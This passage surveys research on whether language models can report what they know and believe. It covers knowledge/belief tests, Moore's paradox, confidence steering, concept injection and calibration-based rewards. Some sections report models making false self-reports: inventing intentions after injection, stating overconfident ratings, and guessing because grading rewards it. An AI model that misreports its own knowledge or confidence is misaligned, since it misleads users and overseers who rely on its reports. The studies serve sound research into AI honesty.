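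However, the gap does not show which estimate to trust. When the gap was wide, the computed value was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A model can be largely coherent without being accurate. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated bettor, which cut the profit the bettor could guarantee by betting on statements and their negations about a hundredfold. But half of the training runs produced uninformative probabilities until Dragonevskiy added a term for calibration. In a later experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent while showing near-total confidence on most questions.

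### Questions about belief and knowledge

Researchers have also tested whether models draw the right conclusions from sentences containing "know" and "believe". In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE from 500 true statements and 500 false variants. Each of its 13 tasks has 1,000 questions, which a model can answer with yes, no or undeterminable. They ran it on 15 models, which newer releases have since replaced.

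One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is always yes. The models were right 92% of the time when p was true but only 54% when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% to 64%. When a user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it could not determine whether the user believed this. The models did better when the believer was someone called James or Mary, answering correctly about 81% of the time when p was false.

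KaBLE's evidence on whether models treat knowledge as factive is harder to interpret. For "I know that p. Is it true that p?", the models were right on 92% of the true statements, compared with 86% when the question came without "I know that p". But a model could do well by checking p and ignoring the word "know", instead of inferring p from "I know that p". False statements would distinguish these two strategies. Suzgun and colleagues did not score them because nobody can know a falsehood, so the correct answer is unclear.

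The nested questions, which begin "James knows that Mary knows that p", are more revealing. Knowledge is factive, meaning that only true things can be known, so p must be true. Yet the models gave that answer only 78% of the time, less often than without the premise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 86% without the premise to 36% with it.

Another task asks whether James himself knows that p. In the standard logics he does:

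1. If Mary knows that p, then p is true, by axiom T.
2. By necessitation, James knows the implication in line 1.
3. James also knows that Mary knows that p, so by axiom K he knows that p.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "undeterminable". Suzgun and colleagues report its score on this task as 100% in their table, where that answer counts as correct, but as 0% in their text, where apparently only "yes" does. "Undeterminable" is defensible if "knows" means explicit knowledge, because a real person in James's position may not have drawn the conclusion.

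### The effect of verbs and instructions

A later study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), suggests that the failures on first-person belief were mostly not failures to understand belief. It tested 10 open models on the first-person task with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", and 28 points higher with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

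The models' written reasoning pointed to a cause. In a sample of replies, 43% checked whether p was true, which the question had not asked. On false statements, these replies were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To find out whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added instructions that required or forbade it. The table gives the share of right answers on false statements:

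| Expression | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| Vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| Am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| Seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 81% |

Much of the time, then, the models could answer the question but instead judged whether p was true. This explains only some of the errors, because for most expressions about a fifth of the answers were still wrong when the instructions forbade fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models.

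### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

This sentence has the form p ∧ ¬Bp, and the puzzle it raises is called Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The sentence can be true, but under KD45 no one can believe it of herself. She would have to believe p and therefore, by axiom 4, believe that she believes p. She would also have to believe that she does not believe p, and axiom D rules out holding both beliefs.

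Zheng and colleagues tested whether models recognise the oddity and whether they do so by reasoning about the speaker. They took 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They then asked 12 models whether the sentence made sense when a speaker called Robin said it sincerely. Overall, the models accepted "but I don't believe that" less often than "but that's okay" and more often than "but it isn't", as people do. Acceptance generally did not rise when the researchers reworded the sentence, so the models had not simply memorised a string of words.

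The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read a worksheet sentence aloud and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". The combination is no longer odd, because someone who reads a sentence aloud does not vouch for it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they did not. In a control version, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. The models' judgements therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

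A model could reach such judgements by working out what state Robin must be in. To test whether models do this, Zheng and colleagues gave each model 12 situations and asked what Robin would be likely to say in each. Separately, they gave the model Robin's words and asked which situations she might be in. A model that reasons from the speaker's state should pick only situations in which it expects Robin to say those words.

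Most of the models gave inconsistent answers about when a speaker would say a sentence and what situation she might be in if she said it. In one situation, the evidence shows that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin still does not believe it. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged that she would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation. But when they were told that she had said it, they judged that she might be in this situation. Without reasoning, such mismatches occurred in 2% to 34% of the situations in which a model had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they occurred in 27% to 58%.

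The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on a remembered rule. In the tests of rewording and reading aloud, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. These texts may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so the mismatches are stronger evidence. The mismatches come mostly from small and medium-sized models, and larger models may differ.

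### Competence with epistemic language and coherent self-reports

The questions in the studies of KaBLE and Moore's paradox are about a user, James and Mary, or Robin. They test whether a model reasons correctly about sentences that mention knowledge and belief. A model could answer every question correctly and still wrongly report that it knows a stranger's birthday. By contrast, the program that diagnoses faults in a heating system correctly reports its own ignorance but could not process a sentence about what James knows.

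The probability experiments use a model's own numbers, but they are numbers about shares, textile plants and labels. The experiments test whether the model's degrees of belief are consistent with one another, but not whether its statements about those degrees are right.

To test the logic directly, researchers could ask a model three questions in separate conversations: what the answer is, whether it knows the answer, and whether it knows whether it knows. Park and colleagues compared replies to the first two, but none of the consistency studies described here included the third. By Fine's theorem, an honest agent that satisfies S4 would never answer no to the third question, because it cannot know that it is ignorant of its own ignorance.

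## Experiments on what the reports are based on

A model may output "I don't know" because it failed to retrieve an answer, or because it has learned to recognise questions that are hard for any model. The difference matters when a model can answer a question that similar models cannot, or cannot answer one that they can. In these cases, a model that only recognises hard questions will tend to give the wrong report, while one whose report depends on its own state can still give the right one.

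Researchers have tried to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing a model with outsiders, altering its activations, and tracing the components that produce its reports.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to her own mind if she can learn things about it that an observer cannot. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for something similar in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families:

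1. Each model answers questions from three sets about facts and two sets of mathematics problems, and the researchers mark the answers.
2. They record the model's activations at the end of each question, before it has produced any of the answer.
3. They train a probe to predict from these activations whether the answer will be right.
4. They train other probes to predict the same thing, but from the activations of a different model that has read the same question.

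If a model's own activations predict its success better than any other model's activations do, they contain information about that success that the others lack. On the full question sets, a model's own activations mostly did not predict better. Gemma's activations had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may represent questions better.

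This comparison can hide a real difference, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 factual questions. A probe that used B's activations to predict perfectly when B would be right would also be correct about A on those 800 questions, even with no information about A. Any advantage from using A's own activations on the other 200 would be easy to miss in the total.

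Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes again, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not train new probes on these questions, because a new probe could have predicted one model's success by learning to reverse the other model's signal. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than the best of the other models' activations did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics, the other models' activations predicted it as well or better.

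The advantage on facts is small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1. When the researchers added a larger Qwen model as another outsider, the difference was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. Judging by the published figures, the models' own activations were also poor predictors on these questions, with AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

The outsider is also at a disadvantage on these questions, because anything in B's activations that predicts B's success now predicts A's failure. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information about B rather than useful information about A. But B's activations could mislead only if they contained information specific to B, so the result would still be evidence that models carry information about their own success.

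Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage holds for facts and not for mathematics because the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent, whereas success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has stored. Results across the models' layers, the successive stages in which they process text, support this explanation. On facts, the advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through, and then grew.

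Much of the predictive signal came from the names and nouns in a question. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of these words, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. A model's success therefore depends heavily on whether it encountered the people and places in the question during training, and models trained on similar text will have encountered many of the same ones.

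### Whether statements show the same advantage

Probes show what researchers can read from a model's activations, but the model's own statements may not use that information. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested statements directly by training a model to predict features of its own output on hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its reply. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the same data. The first model was still better at predicting its own behaviour, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself. According to Ashuach and colleagues, this advantage often appears only in simple settings and does not consistently extend to new kinds of task.

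A model may also predict itself well because it is more similar to itself than to any other model, and it would predict a near copy well for the same reason. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences and by asking it which was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match another model's, even when the two models differ only in the random seed used for training.

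Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers about grammar matched the other's probabilities, but there was no further improvement when the two were the same model. Asking a model and comparing the probabilities it gave to each sentence in a pair both usually picked the grammatical sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly on which pairs the model got right. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about grammar is real but separate from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

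Two differences limit the conflict with Binder's result. Unlike Binder's models, these had no training in predicting their own behavior. The grammar questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model that correctly answers "Is this sentence grammatical?" has not misreported its own state, even if its probabilities favor the opposite answer. The experiment does show that a model's answers and probabilities can disagree, which is a reason for caution about any method that treats one as evidence of the other.

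Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and says she has a fever, her statement is correct and depends on her actual temperature, but she has not introspected.

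They applied the definition to a setting that is also called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or a creature from a video game, and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and no better than chance at either.

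This test is hard because temperature affects only how each word is chosen from probabilities the model has already computed. The activations behind a sentence's first word are the same at every temperature, so the model may have only its own text as evidence of the temperature. Ignorance is different because the failure to retrieve a fact happens inside the model.

### Changing a model's confidence

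Comparisons of this kind reveal correlations. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too. The experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did this for abstention, in four phases:

1. Four models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen, answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and, separately, asked the model how confident it was.
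2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's activations to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. Its token probability from the first phase was the best predictor of which questions it would skip. That probability had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did more than recognise hard questions, because the probability came from its own computation in a phase when it could not abstain.

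The model did not abstain very accurately, though. Only 36% of its original answers were wrong, so it could have avoided every error by abstaining on those questions. Instead, it abstained on 57% of the questions and still answered 13% wrongly. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing the fifth option could therefore mean either "none of these" or "I don't know".

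For the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. Adding the result to the model's activations on new questions, a technique called steering, should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest steering in each direction had these effects:

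| Share of all questions | Towards low confidence | Towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 20% | 50% |
| Answered wrongly | 14% | 43% |

Steering changed how readily Gemma answered but did not make its answers more accurate. Of the answers it gave, 59% were right under low-confidence steering and 54% under high-confidence steering.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to examine how steering had changed abstention. Steering could have shifted probability from the abstention option to the four answers, or it could have changed the rule connecting confidence with abstention, so that Gemma abstained less often at the same level of confidence. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change in the rule. The first share rose to 71% when they allowed for question difficulty.

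This division is less informative than it looks. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability from the fifth option to the others reduces abstention almost by definition. The steering direction may also partly represent a tendency to answer, because the researchers measured "high confidence" by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of abstaining. The phases without steering don't have this problem, because they use a confidence measure taken before the fifth option was added.

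In the fourth phase, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, and the confidence measured in the first phase still predicted their choices. They did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, the instruction told it to answer at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. For DeepSeek's model, the corresponding threshold was 76%, close to the correct 80%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. They excluded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Confidence controls abstention in models that abstain, but how much they abstain depends on the model and the prompt.

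Stated confidence also predicted abstention after the researchers accounted for token probability, and token probability did so after they accounted for stated confidence. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4. The separate effect of stated confidence is surprising because it was the worse guide to correctness. It had a higher calibration error, most of which rescaling removes in excess of that for token probability. Its AUROC, which rescaling cannot change, was also lower, at 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. A model's decision to abstain therefore depends partly on stated confidence, even though token probability predicts correctness better.

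Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about both measures, and neither measure captured all of it. Even after controlling for both, the activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, so something else also influences the choice. This does not seem to be knowledge of which answers are right, because a probe trained to detect correct answers predicted abstention no better than chance after controlling for confidence. Similarly, an agent in Stalnaker's system can tell by introspection whether it has a conviction but not whether the conviction is true.

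### How a model produces its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model computes its stated confidence only on request or already while processing the answer. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer and a line break, then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If the model computes its confidence only on request, those activations should not contain a confidence signal.

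Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that Gemma later stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that the model forms the signal early and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

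The researchers then replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest level. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, restored only part of the lost confidence, so other routes probably contribute.

The clearest result came from moving activations between questions. When the researchers took the activations at the line break from a question the model answered with low confidence and put them into one it answered with high confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Moving activations in the opposite direction raised it. Moving them between questions with similar confidence did not have this effect, which shows that the activations carried information about confidence and not just the content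 of the other question.

These results meet Lindsey's requirement of grounding, because changing the internal state changed the rating. Token probability accounted for only part of the signal, so the rating also reflects other information. The activations at the line break are the same whether the model wrote the answer or a researcher pasted in the same words. The rating therefore reflects how well the answer fits the question rather than a memory of how the model arrived at it.

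A model's confidence rating can be informative and still too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this overconfidence in two models with about 3 billion parameters. They collected the models' wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases this made the models less confident, and the researchers used these cases to trace which components had produced the higher ratings for the wrong answers.

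A small part of each model produced most of the tendency towards high confidence ratings. Keeping 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components preserved at least 70% of the tendency, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same for different question sets. These components raised the model's confidence in its answer largely regardless of whether the answer was right. Post-training may have strengthened this bias, since other researchers have found that models are often more overconfident after it.

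Changing these components greatly improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, steering reduced the Llama model's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. This improvement may come mostly from lower ratings overall rather than from better recognition of errors. The Llama model's Brier score after this steering was 0.161, and a model that was right 20% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.16 and no calibration error.

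The results for Gemma and for the smaller models are compatible if stated confidence combines a signal about the particular answer with a general upward bias. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Raising all the ratings equally would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the model overconfident.

### Reports of injected concepts

Confidence ratings are hard to study because researchers do not know exactly which internal state they are supposed to describe. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model. He got a pattern of activations for a word such as "dust" by asking the model to talk about dust and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one. He added a word's pattern in some trials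 and nothing in others.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Requiring this order rules out cases where the model inferred the injection from its own output. It also bears on Lindsey's requirement, in addition to accuracy, grounding and internality, that the model represent the fact that it is in a certain state. A model pushed to talk about dust might complete "I am thinking about" with "dust" without representing that fact. Answering "yes" when asked whether there is an unusual thought takes a further step, though Lindsey regards his evidence for that step as indirect.

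Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought. Injection also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. The 20% figure dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

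Most trials failed. When the pattern was weak, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied noticing anything and then mentioned the concept, as when a model injected with "ocean" added a remark about calm water. When the pattern was too strong, the output became confused or garbled. Even successful reports contained details about what the injection was like, which nobody could check and the model may have made up.

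In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, it more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, and researchers could make that answer false by changing them.

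Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injected pattern leads to a report in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They added the pattern for a concept to one of ten labelled positions in a text, or to none, and asked the model which position they had changed. On average, the models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and recognised unchanged text 63% to 89% of the time. Results varied widely around these averages. When the digits that labelled the positions were in random order, the Llama model recognised unchanged text only 13% of the time. The figures do not apply to concepts in general, because the researchers selected the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

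The reports depended on two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer guided which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the models mostly stopped naming a position, even if the later heads still carried the location. A model can therefore contain the information for a correct report and still report no change. This looks more like a failure of self-expression than of self-knowledge, as the honesty survey by Li, Yang and colleagues uses those terms.

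Critics of concept injection have raised two other explanations. Some found that injection can make a model more likely to say yes in general, which would make yes-or-no questions unreliable. Asking for one of ten positions reduces this problem. Others argue that a model may only detect that something is abnormal, without representing its own state. Zou and colleagues reject this as an alternative explanation, because detecting an abnormal internal change is a kind of introspection by Lindsey's criteria. For reports of ignorance, that dispute matters less than the difference between the two tasks. An injected concept is present and unusual, whereas ignorance is the absence of an answer and is entirely normal, so a model could be good at detecting injected concepts and poor at detecting its own ignorance.

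### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best-understood mechanism for reporting ignorance seems to depend on whether a name is familiar, without the model looking for an answer. Lindsey describes earlier research he and colleagues did on how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it does not. The part of the model that determined whether a name was familiar appeared to operate separately from the parts that retrieve facts about the person or thing named. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge in this way without inspecting its own activations.

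Such a mechanism works well when a name is completely new to the model, because the model will not know that person's birthday either. It will fail when the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. Adam Kalai has published many papers, so a language model's training data may well include his name often but never his birthday. If familiarity with the name decides whether the model says "I don't know", the model will answer with a date. Nobody has shown that this happened in DeepSeek-V3, but the three different dates it gave are what one would expect if it had.

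This also complicates the distinction between a model consulting its own state and recognising a hard question. Whether a name is familiar depends on what a particular model has read, so a report based on familiarity reflects something about that model. But an outsider can often predict whether a name will be familiar, because famous people are familiar to every model and obscure people to few. Relying on familiarity would therefore give a model a small advantage over outsiders on factual questions, like the one Ashuach and colleagues found.

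### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They asked Llama 3 and Mistral models to complete more than 12,000 factual statements. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in its training text. It may also wrongly complete a similar statement about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", a city it has not learned to associate with her.

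To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the statement and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

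Methods for detecting errors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. When the researchers trained a model to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors and still answer those it got right, it refused 82% of the questions it was meant to refuse. For associated errors, the figure was 33%.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the researchers chose these errors for their dependence on the name. But changing the model's representation of the name, or its activations at the end of the statement, also affected the two kinds of answer in much the same way.

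Associated errors are a minority of errors, but they are concentrated among well-known subjects, where a user might least expect an error. Among the least-known subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. Among the best-known subjects, 52% of the answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones, so nearly three in ten errors came from an association. A user cannot spot these errors by how familiar the name is, because the name is also familiar in the correct answers.

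Ashuach and colleagues cite these findings as evidence against privileged knowledge of correctness, but the findings fit fairly well with their own results. If a model's activations show whether it is recalling something about a subject, they will predict its success better than another model's activations can whenever the two models have stored different things. Its own activations would then have an advantage on factual questions, beginning in the layers where recall takes place, but none on mathematics, where success depends less on recall. The steering results also fit, because confidence can control whether a model abstains even if it reflects the strength of an association and not its truth.

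In the logic's terms, an unassociated error resembles having no view, and an associated error resembles Ramona's false belief that the factory is empty. The first kind of ignorance is much easier to detect from the model's internal state than the second. If an associated error and a correct answer were internally identical, no report based on that state could be right about both. The detection results suggest that some such pairs are nearly identical.

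The reconciliation is incomplete because a model's activations sometimes contain information about truth that its output lacks. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained sometimes picked out a correct answer that the model never gave. But that probe compared different answers to the same question, whereas a model deciding whether to say "I don't know" usually has only its own answer to assess. A model might contain enough information to prefer Honolulu to Chicago when comparing the two, yet show no sign of error when it produces Chicago alone. Running both tests on the same associated errors would settle whether the information is missing or merely unused.

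## Experiments on training models to report what they do not know

A model's internal state often contains more information about its errors than its reports do, so training might improve the reports without teaching the model new facts. What the model learns depends on which replies training rewards, and the usual scoring rule rewards guessing.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give a point only for a right answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better even when p is 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply that contains errors.

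Developers use the same rule in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If only right answers earn points, the model gains nothing by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

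p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 90% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. If it is 60% likely to be right, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

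The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one-in-four chance of being right. Under the usual rule, a model that abstains on those 40 scores 60 and a model that guesses scores about 70. With the 3-point penalty, the first still scores 60, but the second loses about 90 points for its roughly 30 wrong guesses and scores about −20.

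Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to add these penalties to established tests and state the threshold in the instructions. They argue that a separate test of honesty would have little influence if all the well-known tests still rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the case against accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

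A penalty encourages a model to abstain but doesn't help it estimate p. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may assign a high probability to the wrong birthplace, and it will then give that answer under any reasonable threshold.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Scoring rules explain why guessing survives later training, but models already make false statements after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some of these follow from imitating text well, even if every training document is true. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

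- Each training document is an independent sample from an unchanging body of text, and contains at most one fact of the kind in question.
- The facts are arbitrary, like what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model cannot work them out from other facts.
- Far more false statements of this kind are possible than true ones.
- Given the training documents, every statement that does not appear in them is equally likely to be true. (A weaker version of this assumption gives a weaker bound.)

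With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements in the model's output is then at least

S − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by n, the number of documents. C measures the model's miscalibration, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible falsehoods. The last two terms are tiny when there are many documents and the kind of fact has many possible falsehoods.

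S estimates how often a new document will contain a fact that the training data lacked, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If S is 20%, about a fifth of new documents will contain such a fact, so a model that matches the frequencies of ordinary text has to give roughly a fifth of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the rest.

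Here, a model is "calibrated" if it produces statements about as often as they occur in ordinary text. A model that replaces uncertain birthdays with "I don't know" is no longer calibrated in this sense, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date. Its stated confidence can still be calibrated, meaning that it is right on 90% of the answers it calls 90% certain.

A model that abstains can therefore avoid the errors the theorem predicts. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover questions and replies of "I don't know", and they conclude that false statements are inevitable only for models that have had no further training after pretraining. They point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never make a false statement if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

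The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would be wrong about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known papers, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It could explain why a model invents a birthday for a private person, but not why it says Obama was born in Chicago.

### Making truthful confidence the best policy

A reward can also apply to the confidence that a model states. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The squared-error penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

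p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. This property makes squared error a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not proper, because for any p above one half the expected penalty is lowest at q = 1, which would train a model to claim certainty.

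In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a model one point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. If the model states its confidence truthfully, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model cannot gain by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

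The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA set. Each question normally requires combining two passages, which the model receives along with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two passages for a third of the questions and both for another third. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

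| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. On the other six datasets, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the new reward made it much better. The model's ability to separate right from wrong answers, called discrimination, transferred almost completely, but much of the calibration gain on HotpotQA did not. The transfer of discrimination matters more because discrimination is harder to repair than calibration.

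The improvement on HotpotQA is smaller than the fall in ECE suggests. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have an average squared error of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The token probabilities of the model trained with the ordinary reward also separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but their AUROC on the other sets was only 0.60.

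Later work has extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning. *SanSi* (2026) compares a reward based on squared error with direct training on the right answers, using a model that chooses among fixed options. In three runs, the reward gave an ECE of 0.06 to 0.09, against 0.08 to 0.10 for direct training, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

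### Rewards for abstaining

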